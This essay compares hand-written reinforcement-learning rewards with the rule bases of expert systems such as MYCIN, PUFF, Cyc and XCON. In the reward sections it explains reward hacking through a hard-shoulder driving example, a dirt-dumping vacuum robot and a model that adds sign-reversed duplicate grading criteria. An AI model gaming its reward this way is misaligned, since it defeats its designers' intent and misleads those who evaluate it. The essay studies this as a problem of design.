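# Do hand-written reward functions repeat the knowledge acquisition problem of expert systems?

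## Rules, rewards and the four difficulties of writing knowledge down

An expert system is a computer program that solves problems in a narrow field by applying rules that people wrote down after questioning human experts. American universities built the first ones in the 1960s and 1970s for tasks such as identifying molecules and choosing antibiotics, and by the early 1980s governments in Britain, Europe and Japan were paying for more. Many were brittle and expensive to maintain. Their builders blamed much of this on knowledge acquisition, which means getting expertise out of people and into a form a program can use.

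In reinforcement learning, a formula called the reward function scores the system's behavior, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Nobody has to write down what the system should do in each situation, but somebody still has to supply the formula. People often write it by hand as a list of things to measure, with a number for how much each one counts. They may face the same problems as the builders of expert systems, or they may avoid most of them.

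### How an expert system reaches a conclusion

Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, defined these programs by the "substantial knowledge of specific areas of expertise" that they apply to a problem. In practice that knowledge usually took the form of if-then rules. PUFF, which Stanford researchers built with the Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco to diagnose lung disease, had 55 of them. The Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, printed Rule 31, which comes to this in plain words:

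IF the patient's airways are at least mildly obstructed, AND the passage of gas from the lungs into the blood is at least mildly impaired, AND the lungs hold at least 110 percent of the predicted volume, AND the share of air left after breathing out is at least 10 points above prediction, THEN there is strong evidence (0.9, where the maximum is 1) that the disease is emphysema.

One patient in the paper had a lung volume of 127 percent, a difference of 21 points, bad obstruction and poor gas transfer. All four conditions held, so the printed report included emphysema.

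Most conclusions need several rules in a row. MYCIN, an earlier Stanford program for blood infections and meningitis, worked backwards from the question it had to settle. Suppose it has to identify a bacterium's family. Rule 37 can do this if four conditions hold. The laboratory supplies the first two: the bacterium is rod-shaped and "gram-negative", meaning that it fails to hold a standard stain. The third is that the bacterium can live with or without oxygen, which the program concludes with strength 0.8 from another rule, Rule 27. The fourth is that the patient caught the infection outside a hospital, which the program checks with the doctor. If this holds too, MYCIN concludes with strength 0.8 that the bacterium is one of the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*.

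The part of the program that strings rules together was easy to reuse. The Stanford team built PUFF by replacing MYCIN's rules about infections with rules about lungs. All of PUFF's knowledge about lung diagnosis was in its rules, and no medical textbook contained them. Feigenbaum called them the "partly-public, partly-private" knowledge of one expert at the hospital.

A knowledge engineer questions experts and turns their answers into rules. *Automated Knowledge Acquisition for Expert Systems* (Vlaanderen, 1990) divides this job into stages. The engineer agrees with the expert on the problem the program should solve, draws out the main concepts and how they relate, writes them in a formal notation, builds a prototype, and tests it on hard cases to find the weak spots. The last stage sends the engineer back to the expert again and again. The PUFF team drew its rules from 100 carefully chosen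 cases, and the expert was sometimes surprised and sometimes frustrated by the gaps, the inconsistencies and the wrong diagnoses that followed logically from the rules so far.

According to Feigenbaum, this was slow because an expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing", and what the masters of a craft really know is not in the books they write. In the same paper, he called acquiring knowledge of a field "the bottleneck problem" in building useful systems, and said his group had built a program called META-DENDRAL partly to get around it. The program inferred rules of chemistry from laboratory measurements on known molecules, and the resulting rule sets rivaled those that the group's own experts had supplied.

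Vlaanderen reported that by 1990 most articles on knowledge acquisition repeated this complaint. PUFF itself, however, is weak evidence for it. Building PUFF took less than 50 hours of the expert's time, and on 150 new cases its diagnoses agreed with the expert's between about 90 and 100 percent of the time. Lung-function testing is a narrow, well-measured area of medicine, which probably helped.

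### How a reward works

In reinforcement learning, the behavior under training is the policy: what the system does in each situation. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a mapping from situations to probabilities over actions. The simplest hand-written reward is a weighted sum:

R = w1·f1 + w2·f2 + ... + wn·fn

Each f is a feature, a measurable property of a situation or an answer. Each w is a weight, a number that sets how much the feature counts. Abbeel and Ng's examples of features for highway driving include whether the car has just hit another car and whether it is in the middle lane.

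Imagine an engineer who writes a driving reward with three features. The first, f1, is speed as a fraction of the limit. The second, f2, is 1 when the car follows too closely and 0 otherwise. The third, f3, is 1 in the middle lane and 0 elsewhere. The engineer picks weights of 1, −0.5 and 0.1. A steady car in the middle lane at 80 percent of the limit, well back from the traffic, then earns

R = 1×0.8 − 0.5×0 + 0.1×1 = 0.9

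while a tailgater doing the full limit in the outer lane earns

R = 1×1 − 0.5×1 + 0.1×0 = 0.5

The steady car wins, as it should.

Training compares whole stretches of behavior, usually by adding up the reward over time and multiplying it by a constant factor γ, a little below 1, for each step of delay. With γ at 0.99, a car that earns 0.9 at every step collects 90 in total and the tailgater collects 50. Abbeel and Ng show that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, the value of a policy is w1·μ1 + ... + wn·μn, where each μ is the expected discounted total of one feature under that policy. Once those feature totals are fixed, the ranking of policies depends only on the weights.

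A third car drives at the full speed limit along the hard shoulder, where there are no other cars to tailgate. Its reward is 1×1 − 0.5×0 + 0.1×0 = 1.0, higher than the steady car's 0.9. The engineer never imagined a car using the hard shoulder, so wrote no feature for it. Raising the written reward while doing worse at what its authors wanted is called reward hacking. In a well-known textbook example, a vacuum robot earns reward for cleaning up dirt, so its best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, forever.

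A reward differs from a rule because training changes behavior to increase the reward. PUFF executes Rule 31 as written. If the 110 percent threshold is off, some patients get a wrong diagnosis, but their lungs don't change in response to the threshold, and a doctor who notices the error can trace the rule and fix it. Training tries out behavior and reinforces whatever scores well, so when a reward formula gives a high score to something its author didn't intend, training pushes behavior toward it.

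The same thing can happen when the reward comes from grading text. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), a paper on grading criteria for language models, gives the example of a user who asks for help to "improve my Spanish". Criteria that take the request at face value give credit for beginner vocabulary lists, whatever the user's level. In an exam, this would mean one badly marked answer, but the paper argues that in training it teaches the model to prefer surface wording over context in general.

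Writing a reward has an advantage over writing rules, because training works out the steps that nobody wrote. A trained policy does something in every situation, including thousands that the author of the reward never thought about. A rule-based program can draw no conclusion when none of its rules match. For example, when a MYCIN user asked why it had not considered streptococcus, the program cited a rule that required a round bacterium. This one was a rod, so the rule did not apply.

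### The four difficulties

Writing down expertise poses four difficulties: elicitation, coverage, interaction and upkeep. Each has a recognizable form in a rule base, but its equivalent in a reward function needs careful definition.

The elicitation difficulty is that experts cannot fully state what they know. Vlaanderen describes a mismatch of completeness, in which a program needs all the relevant knowledge but a human expert can put much of it into words only when a question or a live case calls it up. If reward functions share this difficulty, some people who do a task well should still be unable to write down its features or weights. Abbeel and Ng list half a dozen things a driver trades off, from following distance to staying away from the curb, and then say that, though competent drivers, they could not confidently specify a reward for driving well. They could name the features easily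 but not set the weights. They add that the goal may be easy to state in English (they suggest "personal happiness") and still be hard to turn into a function of anything a car can measure. Another sign would be researchers giving up on asking experts for their criteria. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) infers experts' criteria from the comments they leave in the margins of documents, and treats its first list only as a hypothesis about what the commenters had in mind.

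Coverage is the difficulty that written items miss cases that matter. PUFF's early gaps are an example from rules, and the car on the hard shoulder is one from rewards. Bad behavior alone is weak evidence of a coverage problem, because training can also fail. Showing a coverage problem requires a policy that scores well on every written item, but that people who look at the result judge worse on some property no item measures.

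Interaction means that changing one item alters the effect of others. Suppose the engineer finds the steady car too slow and raises the weight on speed from 1 to 4. The steady car now earns 3.3 and the tailgater 3.5. The penalty for tailgating is still −0.5, but it no longer makes tailgating the worse choice. Some interaction is harmless, because weights are meant to trade one feature against another. It becomes a difficulty when the engineer cannot foresee the effect and has to keep retraining, checking the result and adjusting.

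Written criteria can also cancel each other out. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) describes a run in which a language model, adding grading criteria during training, copied two existing ones word for word but reversed their signs. Each pair then contributed nothing to the score. This happened in a rival method used as a baseline, and a machine wrote the criteria, so it is evidence about lists of weighted items but only weak evidence about human experts.

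Upkeep is the continuing work of keeping written items correct as the world or the system changes. The standard example among expert systems is XCON, which chose the components for customers' orders at the computer maker Digital Equipment. A reward can also become outdated when roads, laws or medical guidelines change. Unlike a rule base, it can also become outdated because the policy it trains changes. *CriPO* (2026), which trains language models on criteria for medicine and science, lists as a limitation that its criteria stay fixed while the model changes. Criteria that were informative early on may become less useful, and new weaknesses may have no criterion. This concern is plausible, but it is not a measured result. Firmer evidence would be records of how often people revise a reward and how much work that takes, or a comparison in which training with frozen criteria does worse than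 training with revised ones.

### Two opening arguments

The argument that history is repeating itself starts with people's daily work. *Position* (2024) says that successes in robotics look like the product of one general learning algorithm but depend on immense manual engineering for each task. The paper argues for automating this engineering and calls it the "primary bottleneck", using the same word, "bottleneck", that Feigenbaum used. Hand-built rewards are only part of this engineering, which also includes other choices about the training environment.

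Language models have brought the experts themselves back in, through rubrics, which are written lists of weighted criteria for grading an answer. *DR Tulu* (2025) observes that such approaches typically rely on human experts to write the rubrics and refine them repeatedly, unless reference answers are available. The procedure in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) would look familiar to a knowledge engineer of 1977. Experts grade examples, and their judgments become a short list of named criteria. The list must then reproduce the experts' ranking before anyone trains on it. In the paper's pilot, which concerned rewriting search queries, a language model marks each of four criteria 0, 1 or 2, and the reward is the weighted sum of the marks after division by 2. (The pilot used general-purpose criteria; the design swaps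 in expert ones for specialist fields.)

The advantages claimed for weighted lists and rules also match. The paper recommends a weighted list because people can trace a low score to one criterion, then inspect and correct that criterion. Feigenbaum recommended rules because people could add, remove or change them one at a time, though he warned that rules cannot make knowledge modular if the field is not.

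The argument is that the four difficulties came from writing expertise down item by item, and had little to do with the if-then format. People are again writing expertise down this way, so the conclusion is that they should expect the same difficulties, plus reward hacking. Someone who rejects this conclusion will probably dispute the first claim and say that the difficulties came from what the rules had to describe, which was how to do the job.

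The opposing argument goes back to Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who in 2000 ranked the reward above the policy as a way of describing a task. *Learning from humans*, in The Gradient, quotes them calling the reward the most "succinct, robust, and transferable" definition of the task. An expert system's rules describe how to reach an answer, whereas a reward describes only what a good result looks like, and training finds a way to produce it. Feigenbaum pictured computing as a spectrum from HOW, where the user gives step-by-step instructions, to WHAT, where the user merely states the problem, and he saw progress as movement toward WHAT. A reward is much closer to the WHAT end of that spectrum than any rule base.

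One of Abbeel and Ng's experiments shows how much shorter a reward function can be than a policy. A simulated agent moves in four directions on a grid of 128 by 128 squares. Writing the policy by hand would mean choosing a direction for each of the 16,384 squares. The reward function needs only one number for each of 64 large blocks, and because each block has a 90 percent chance of having a reward of zero, typically only about six of those numbers matter. The reward function can also stay the same when the policy has to change. In this grid, 30 percent of moves fail and send the agent in a random direction. If that percentage changed, the best route might change too, but the blocks with rewards would stay where they were, and the agent could be retrained with the same numbers.

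If this is right, the knowledge acquisition bottleneck should shrink as the amount of writing does. Experts would have fewer items to articulate and revise, and fewer items could conflict. The argument assumes that the features are already available, as they are in a grid, and that a short description is also correct. Ng and Russell used their sentence to support a method that infers rewards from an expert's behavior, so that people don't have to write them. Four years later, Abbeel and Ng wrote that specifying a reward is often easier than specifying a policy, but added in the next sentence that even the reward is "frequently difficult to specify manually".

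## MYCIN and Cyc: what experts could not say and what the rules left out

MYCIN, the Stanford program for blood infections and meningitis, is a good case for studying the four difficulties because its builders published so much about what went wrong. The 754-page *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984) covers the project's experiments and includes staff emails and several results that contradicted the team's early assumptions.

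### Getting the rules out of the doctors

Edward Shortliffe built MYCIN for his doctorate and acted as its first knowledge engineer. Doctors told him which rule to add or change, and he put it into the program. He then reran old cases, took any new mistakes back to the doctors, and let them try fresh cases until they found another error. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter of the book, describes this loop and lists the time it took as one of the key problems in building an expert system.

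By 1973 the team had run about a hundred blood infection cases through the program, according to *The Problem of Evaluation*. A rule that corrected one patient's diagnosis could make another's wrong, so the team kept a library of old cases that it could rerun overnight. The rule base grew from 200 rules in 1975 to about 500.

*Major Lessons from This Work* explains that the rules doctors first gave were often too general, and that running cases was often the best way to find the errors. *Interaction with Expert*, a page from the University of Texas, has an example from a medical program. The program gave lung cancer a score of 0.81 for a 17-year-old with a persistent fever, headache, lethargy and heart symptoms. The correct diagnosis was endocarditis, an infection of the heart's lining. The expert agreed that lung cancer fitted the symptoms, but said that nobody would expect it in a patient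 so young. Presumably this had seemed too obvious to mention until the program got it wrong. The builders then added rules to exclude certain cancers in young people.

The MYCIN team had assumed that an expert could write a new rule without looking at the others. But some experts did better when they saw similar rules first, mostly because they had trouble deciding how strong to make the new one. They also sometimes needed to know how the program would use the new rule. The team had no tools for reconciling experts who thought in different concepts, and the best solution it found was to put one person, a "czar", in charge of keeping the rule base consistent.

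Randall Davis wrote TEIRESIAS to speed up corrections to MYCIN by helping doctors find faulty rules without an engineer. Davis (1979), in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, describes a case in which MYCIN lists *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas* as likely causes and the doctor rejects *Pseudomonas*. TEIRESIAS displays the rule responsible, Rule 184, which gives weak evidence (0.3) for *Pseudomonas* if the bacterium's family is unknown and three other conditions hold. The doctor replies that MYCIN should have determined the family, which is the Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS then lists two rules that could have identified it and marks the condition that blocked each one. The doctor thinks both rules are right, so a rule must be missing, and TEIRESIAS prompts the doctor for one that would identify the family in this patient.

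Davis points out that this request is much narrower than "discuss bacteremia" (infection of the blood), and that it can draw out a rule the doctor has never put into words. The demonstration is weaker evidence of that, because Davis created the gap by deleting an existing rule, so somebody had already stated the missing knowledge. TEIRESIAS was also built on the assumption that MYCIN's basic way of reasoning was sound, so it could help with a missing rule but not with a bad approach to the problem. The infectious disease specialists never used the whole program routinely, although the team reused much of it in later tools.

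### What a certainty factor had to carry

Doctors used words like "suggests" when they explained their rules, so each rule needed a number for how strongly its evidence supported its conclusion. The team called this number a certainty factor. One rule from 1974 runs as follows, in plain words:

IF the bacterium is gram-negative, AND it is rod-shaped, AND it grows without oxygen, AND it came from the patient's blood, AND it entered the body through the gut, THEN there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.9) that it is *Bacteroides*.

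The rule's author set the 0.9 by answering an on-screen question that called for a rating of the conclusion from 1 to 10. To apply a rule, MYCIN multiplies the certainty of the weakest condition by this factor. Suppose the doctor is sure of the first four conditions but only 0.6 sure about the gut. The evidence for *Bacteroides* is then 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54.

If another rule supports the same conclusion with a strength of 0.3, MYCIN closes 30 percent of the remaining gap to 1:

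0.54 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.54) = 0.678

The factor in the rule for burned patients combines how likely a *Pseudomonas* infection is with how bad it would be to miss one. *Pseudomonas* is only one of the bacteria that can infect a burn, but it is aggressive, often fatal and resistant to most common antibiotics. The rule gives it extra weight so that the treatment will cover it. In principle the team could have separated likelihood from severity, but the specialists were unwilling or unable to supply figures that precise. The −0.5 for tailgating in the driving reward is ambiguous in the same way, because it has to reflect both how often tailgating causes a crash and how bad a crash is.

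Certainty factors also interacted in ways that were hard to foresee. MYCIN treated any conclusion at 0.2 or below as unknown, mainly to avoid asking doctors about remote possibilities. If two rules each gave streptococcus 0.1, the combined value was 0.19, so the program ignored it. A third such rule would raise the value to 0.271, and the program would then consider streptococcus.

MYCIN's original formula subtracted the score against a conclusion from the score for it, so one piece of contrary evidence could cancel most of the support from many rules. Eight or nine rules in favor might bring a conclusion to 0.999, but a single rule against it, at 0.8, cut that to 0.199, just under the cutoff. MYCIN occasionally drew wrong conclusions as a result. Bill van Melle's revised formula, from around 1977, divides the difference by 1 minus the smaller of the two scores. The same case then gives 0.199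 / 0.2, or 0.995.

Even the way an author laid out a rule could change the strength of its conclusion. Suppose a rule with a factor of 0.5 should apply if A, B or C is true. MYCIN's format required three separate rules, so if all three conditions held, the combined factor was 0.875 instead of 0.5. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, the chapter that discusses these flaws, reports that the team never fixed this one because no clear need arose.

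In February 1976 the MYCIN team argued by email about how to set the certainty factors in its rules. Victor Yu, the doctor writing the meningitis rules, wanted many small clues to add up, so he used factors as low as 0.05, 0.1 and 0.15. He had to adjust them before he found a scale that worked with the program's 0.2 cutoff. After that he kept to the scale, and when the program went wrong he looked for missing information instead of changing the factors. William Clancey, then a student on the project, doubted that anyone could weigh such a small clue without knowing the rest of the case. He also thought that changing the factors to improve the program's results contradicted the idea that each rule is an independent piece of knowledge. Jan Aikins wondered whether a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without hurting Yu's system. An engineer who adds a term to someone else's reward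 function has good reason to ask the same question.

### Did the exact numbers matter?

In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper reran ten meningitis cases through MYCIN after rounding every certainty factor to a coarser scale. The original scale had 1,000 steps between 0 and 1. On a five-step scale, every factor became 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1.

| Steps on the scale | Cases (of ten) where the list of bacteria changed | Cases where the treatment changed too |
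|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 |

With the factors limited to 0, 0.5 and 1, seven of the ten patients would still have received the same drugs. The five-step scale changed nobody's treatment, even though it could be expected to distort small factors like Yu's by turning 0.05 into 0 and 0.15 into 0.2. Clancey had reason to worry about those numbers, but their exact values made little practical difference in these ten cases. The team concluded that the exact factors mattered less than the content of the rules, and told rule writers not to worry about the difference between 0.7 and 0.8.

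This is encouraging for anyone who has to write weights by hand, but MYCIN was unusually tolerant of imprecise weights. Its chains of reasoning were short, and a single rule often settled a conclusion. It needed to identify a group of likely bacteria rather than the single best candidate, and one drug often covers several of them. Errors matter more in training. Rounding moves weights up or down without regard to the result, but training steers a policy toward whatever the weights overvalue, even by as little as the 0.1 by which the car on the hard shoulder scored higher.

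The other half of the finding, that content matters more than numbers, probably applies better to reward functions. The driving reward had no feature for the hard shoulder, and choosing the weights more carefully would not have added one.

### High marks and no patients

In the first two evaluations of MYCIN, experts approved about 75 percent of its advice. The team was disappointed, but the experts had known they were judging a computer, and nobody had measured how often they would approve of each other's advice. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) addressed both problems. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult and varied meningitis cases from a county hospital. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The treatment each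 patient had actually received served as a tenth prescription. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one set came from a program.

A prescription passed if the rater would have prescribed the same treatment or considered it an acceptable alternative. MYCIN's prescriptions passed in 52 of 80 ratings, or 65 percent. The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5 percent, and the best of them scored 62.5 percent. The treatments the patients actually received scored 57.5 percent, the resident's 45 percent and the student's 30 percent. MYCIN also covered every treatable infection, as did three of the faculty specialists and the patients' own doctors.

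MYCIN led the best specialist by two ratings across ten cases, so the study is better evidence that it matched the specialists than that it beat them. *The Problem of Evaluation* later analyzed the same data and found that two raters would disagree about four times in ten on whether a prescription was acceptable. MYCIN also worked from summaries, so a person had already examined the patient and decided what to write down.

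Even so, this is a strong result for written rules. Sociologists who think much expertise is tacit have to explain how 500 rules did so well, at least on a narrow problem with tidy data.

No hospital ever used MYCIN routinely, mostly for reasons that had little to do with knowledge acquisition. The team planned to try it on the wards but never did, and shelved the infection rules in 1978. A consultation meant typing answers to 50 or 60 questions, some of which other computers in the building could have answered. The software needed expensive machines and covered too few diseases to justify them. The National Institutes of Health supported the project for three years, after which the team found money only for the computer science. The doctors at the team's teaching hospital either did not need help with antibiotics or did not want it. *Major Lessons from This Work* describes as "naive" the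 original belief that a good enough program would spread by itself.

### What the rules left out

The Stanford computer scientist John McCarthy asked experts whether doctors should be able to buy MYCIN on cassette. In *Some Expert System Need Common Sense* (1984), he reports that some said yes, if there were a way to keep it current. For example, somebody would have had to add Legionnaires' disease, which doctors came to understand only after the team had finished the program. When a user entered the name of a new bacterium, MYCIN replied "unrecognized response". Other experts told McCarthy that MYCIN was nowhere near usable except in experiments, because it could not detect when a case was beyond its limits.

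McCarthy called such programs brittle, meaning they are hard to extend beyond what their designers had in mind and usually don't recognize their own limits. In his example, a patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines, and MYCIN recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of cholera long before then. MYCIN's vocabulary included bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics, but not illness or death.

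The example is a little unfair, since nobody built MYCIN to treat cholera, and McCarthy grants that a doctor would know to treat the diarrhea too. But it clearly illustrates the coverage difficulty. Tetracycline is a sensible choice for killing the bacteria, but the program had no way to represent that the patient also needs to survive. A reward that counted only dead bacteria would have the same gap, and no doctor would be there during training to notice it.

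Clancey found a different kind of omission when he built GUIDON, a tutoring program, on top of MYCIN's rule base. The rules were not good enough to teach students, though the team had assumed that rules good enough to treat patients would be. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983), Clancey argued that the rules left out how their concepts fit together, what strategy they followed, and what justified them.

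One of Clancey's examples is a rule against giving tetracycline to children under eight. The drug stains growing teeth, but the rule does not include this reason. A doctor who knows it can see that stained teeth may be acceptable if the drug would save the child's life. Someone with only the rule can't tell whether it protects the child's appearance or life. Another rule checks that the patient is at least 17 before it considers alcoholism. The age condition keeps MYCIN from asking whether a small child is an alcoholic, but in the rule it looks exactly like a medical fact about the disease.

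Bobrow and colleagues called MYCIN "shallow" because it had no model of how diseases cause symptoms or how treatments cure them. The evaluation suggests that a program can prescribe well without such a model, but it is harder to maintain because people have to change rules whose purpose nobody recorded. Clancey argued that writing down the structure, strategy and reasons behind the rules would make the system easier to understand and modify. A reward function made of features and weights is also usually written without recorded reasons, so the next engineer may not know why a term is there or what would happen without it.

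### Cyc and the price of common sense

Douglas Lenat believed that the cure for brittleness was to write down much more knowledge. In 1984 he started the Cyc project at a research consortium in Austin, Texas. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) argued in *CYC* that when people's specialist knowledge runs out, they cope with surprises by falling back on general knowledge or on an analogy with another subject. Expert systems lacked both. A program with enough common sense would know, for instance, that curing an infection cannot help a patient who has already died.

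Cyc's builders also expected common sense to ease knowledge acquisition. To add a new concept, a person would copy the most similar one already in Cyc and edit the differences, so the work should get easier as the collection grew. The builders had considered machine learning and language understanding as ways around the bottleneck, but thought both had failed to scale up because programs lacked this same basic knowledge. They planned to start with about 400 encyclopedia articles and write down what a reader already has to know to make sense of them. Much of this is so obvious that encyclopedias leave it out, such as the fact that people stop buying things once they are dead.

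In 1986 Lenat estimated that building Cyc would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. By 1995 he reported about a million handcrafted statements and a hundred person-years of work. Yuxi Liu's 2025 history of the project puts the eventual total at about 30 million statements, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. Statements and rules are not quite the same unit, but the labor came to nearly six times the estimate. Cyc still could not learn most new things by reading, as Lenat had hoped it would.

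The work did lead to usable software. Medical researchers at the Cleveland Clinic used Cyc to help turn questions in English into searches of patient records, and Lenat's company, Cycorp, sold its services to government and business. But each of these specialized applications needed knowledge of its own field in addition to Cyc's common-sense knowledge.

In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), Lenat and Gary Marcus argued that a system like Cyc can show every step of its reasoning and the source of each piece of knowledge, which language models cannot reliably do. They also argued that trustworthy AI will need to combine both kinds of system. Pedro Domingos, a machine learning researcher, considered Cyc a failure because people had to supply it with knowledge endlessly and it could not learn for itself.

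In an earlier article, from 2015, Marcus and Ernest Davis made the more basic complaint that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc's knowledge and abilities. MYCIN's builders had a blinded comparison with specialists after seven years, but three decades into Cyc, outsiders still had no similar way to tell how much of common sense it covered or how much remained to be written.

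## XCON at Digital Equipment: the cost of keeping rules current

Digital Equipment used XCON in its factories for years, whereas no hospital came to depend on MYCIN. The company let customers choose the individual parts of their computers, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. Before a factory could build one, staff called technical editors had to go through the order by hand, add any missing parts, such as a cable or a cabinet, and work out where each of about 90 components would go. This work had become a bottleneck, and Digital's several attempts to write a conventional program for it had all failed.

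In December 1978 John McDermott, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, started building a rule-based program to configure orders for Digital's VAX computers. He called it R1, and Digital's staff knew it as XCON. His paper *The Formative Years* (1981) records how many rules the program had at each stage and why the number changed, which makes XCON the best case for studying the upkeep of rules.

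### How XCON completed an order

XCON worked forwards from an order, unlike MYCIN, which worked backwards from a question. Its database held the components Digital sold for one model of computer, 420 of them at first, with about eight properties for each. Its working memory held the order and the part of the configuration finished so far. McDermott's *R1* (1980) describes how the program applied its rules in a cycle. It found every rule whose conditions matched the working memory, picked one and carried out its action. The action changed the working memory, so different rules matched when the cycle started again.

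One of the rules comes to this in plain words:

IF the current task is assigning devices to controllers, AND there is an unassigned disk drive with two ports, AND the type of controller it needs is known, AND there are two such controllers with nothing attached to them, AND the number of devices they can support is known, THEN assign the drive to both controllers, and note that the two are now linked and that each supports one device.

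An average order took 1,056 of these steps. XCON rarely had to undo one, because the rules usually contained enough knowledge to get each step right the first time.

Often several rules matched at once. If one rule had all of another's conditions plus others, the program chose the more specific rule, since someone had presumably written it for that situation. This let the builders start with a general rule and add exceptions later.

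### Why the rule base kept growing

The first version had about 250 rules, took three months of one person's time and could configure simple orders. McDermott guessed from its mistakes on harder orders that it had half the knowledge it needed. The share was closer to a third, because five months later the system had about 750 rules, with special cases having taken twice as many as the basic task.

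The experts supplied most of this knowledge by reviewing configurations that XCON had got wrong. A single mistake usually led to several new rules, because it reminded the expert of related situations that nobody had mentioned. For two parts of the job, the experts insisted that they had explained everything, so McDermott wrote those parts as ordinary code. They had not, and the code later had to be rewritten as rules.

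In the autumn of 1979, six experts checked XCON's work on 50 recent orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. They were impressed, and Digital began using the program regularly in January 1980, expecting it to get at least 90 percent of orders right before long. But between May and December, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40 percent of orders. The reports were split fairly evenly among wrong rules, missing rules, wrong component descriptions, data entry errors, and false alarms.

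If each group was about a fifth of the total, wrong or missing rules affected roughly 16 percent of orders, and wrong component descriptions another 8 percent. The combined 24 percent is the same rate as 12 mistakes in 50 orders, even though the team had fixed all 12. Orders had become more complex in the meantime, but McDermott's main explanation was that XCON had still processed only a tiny fraction of the orders that customers could place. The test on 50 orders gave little indication of how long this coverage difficulty would last.

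In the spring of 1980 McDermott and three colleagues rewrote XCON in a newer version of its programming language and cut the rule base from 750 rules to about 500. Some of the reduction came from the new language and from dropping tests that had proved unnecessary. But they removed about 150 rules because the rules were redundant, could be replaced by more general ones, or did a job that could be done more simply. McDermott concluded that experts reveal their knowledge piece by piece, that adding it this way makes a rule base convoluted, and that XCON would probably need rewriting again.

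By December the total was back up to about 850. McDermott's figures show where the new rules came from:

| Reason for the new rules in 1980 | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Filling gaps that problem reports had revealed | 100 |
| Following a particular customer's own requirements | 100 |
| Planning where cabinets would stand in the customer's room | 100 |
| Configuring incomplete orders a second time, without adding parts | 50 |

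About 250 of these 350 rules gave XCON more to do, and only 100 corrected what it already did.

The last item in the table came from a complaint by a factory manager in July 1980, who said that XCON was less useful than it could be because it added missing parts to incomplete orders. This shocked McDermott, since adding missing parts was one of the main reasons for building the program. But about 20 percent of the orders the factory received were incomplete, and for those it built what it could and asked the customer about the rest. A diagram that included parts nobody had ordered was no use for assembly. The people who wrote the rules had misunderstood what the factory needed, and they would have made the same mistake in a reward function, where rewarding completed orders would have trained a policy to add the missing parts.

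Supporting new products required more rules. Digital extended XCON from one model to a second in 1980, and by November 1983 to every system it sold in significant volume, according to KubeDojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune*, an online history of the project. It reports that XCON then had about 3,300 rules and 5,500 component descriptions. *R1 And Beyond*, an edited version of a talk that Stephen Polit of Digital gave at a 1983 conference, gives a lower figure of 2,500 rules. By KubeDojo's figures, the number of component descriptions had multiplied by 13 since 1979 and the number of rules by a little over four. Keeping facts about parts in a database probably slowed the growth in rules, since a new disk drive that behaved like an old one might need only a new entry.

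*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reported that XCON had 6,200 rules by 1987 and that about half of them changed every year. That is about 3,100 rules a year, or 60 a week. Between 1983 and 1987 the rule base grew by an average of roughly 900 rules a year, less than a third of the number that changed, so most of the changes were probably edits to existing rules or replacements for them.

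### How a new rule changes what old rules do

Some of the work came from the way rules affected one another. Imagine a much smaller configuration program, for cabinets with two shelves each. It places disk drives first and then everything else, using three rules:

- Rule 1: IF a disk drive has no place, AND a cabinet has a free shelf, THEN put the drive on the highest free shelf.
- Rule 2: IF a printer controller has no place, AND the bottom shelf of a cabinet is free, THEN put the controller there. (Its cable is too short to reach from the top.)
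- Rule 3: IF a part has no place, AND no free shelf suits it, THEN add another cabinet to the order.

A customer orders one cabinet, one disk drive and one printer controller. Rule 1 puts the drive on the top shelf, Rule 2 puts the controller on the bottom shelf, and the order is finished.

Then Digital brings out a heavier drive, and the technicians complain about lifting it to the top shelf. An engineer adds Rule 4:

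- Rule 4: IF a disk drive has no place, AND a cabinet has a free shelf, AND the drive is a heavy model, THEN put the drive on the lowest free shelf.

The next customer orders the same system with the heavy drive. Rule 4 has all of Rule 1's conditions and one more, so the program applies it first and puts the drive on the bottom shelf. Now Rule 2 doesn't match, because the only bottom shelf is full. Rule 3 does match, so the program adds a second cabinet, and Rule 2 puts the controller in it.

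The customer pays for an extra cabinet so that a technician doesn't have to lift a disk drive. Nobody would have chosen this result, though each of the four rules is sensible by itself. An engineer who investigates the unwanted cabinet will probably start with Rule 3, which worked as its author intended. The quickest fix is to add a fifth rule for heavy drives in orders that include a printer controller, but then the next engineer has one more rule to check.

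In XCON, an average of three other rules could follow each rule, and configuring an order took about a thousand steps. Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, argue that built-in preferences for some rules over others make large rule bases hard to predict. An engineer who reads a rule can see when it might apply, but not which other rules will take precedence over it.

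McDermott's experience in 1980 was much better than this suggests. The team added the second pass and the customer-specific requirements with almost no change to the existing rules, although nobody had planned for either. Correcting an error usually meant changing one rule or splitting it in two. Grouping the rules by subtask helped, because a rule about disk drives could not interfere while the program was working on something else.

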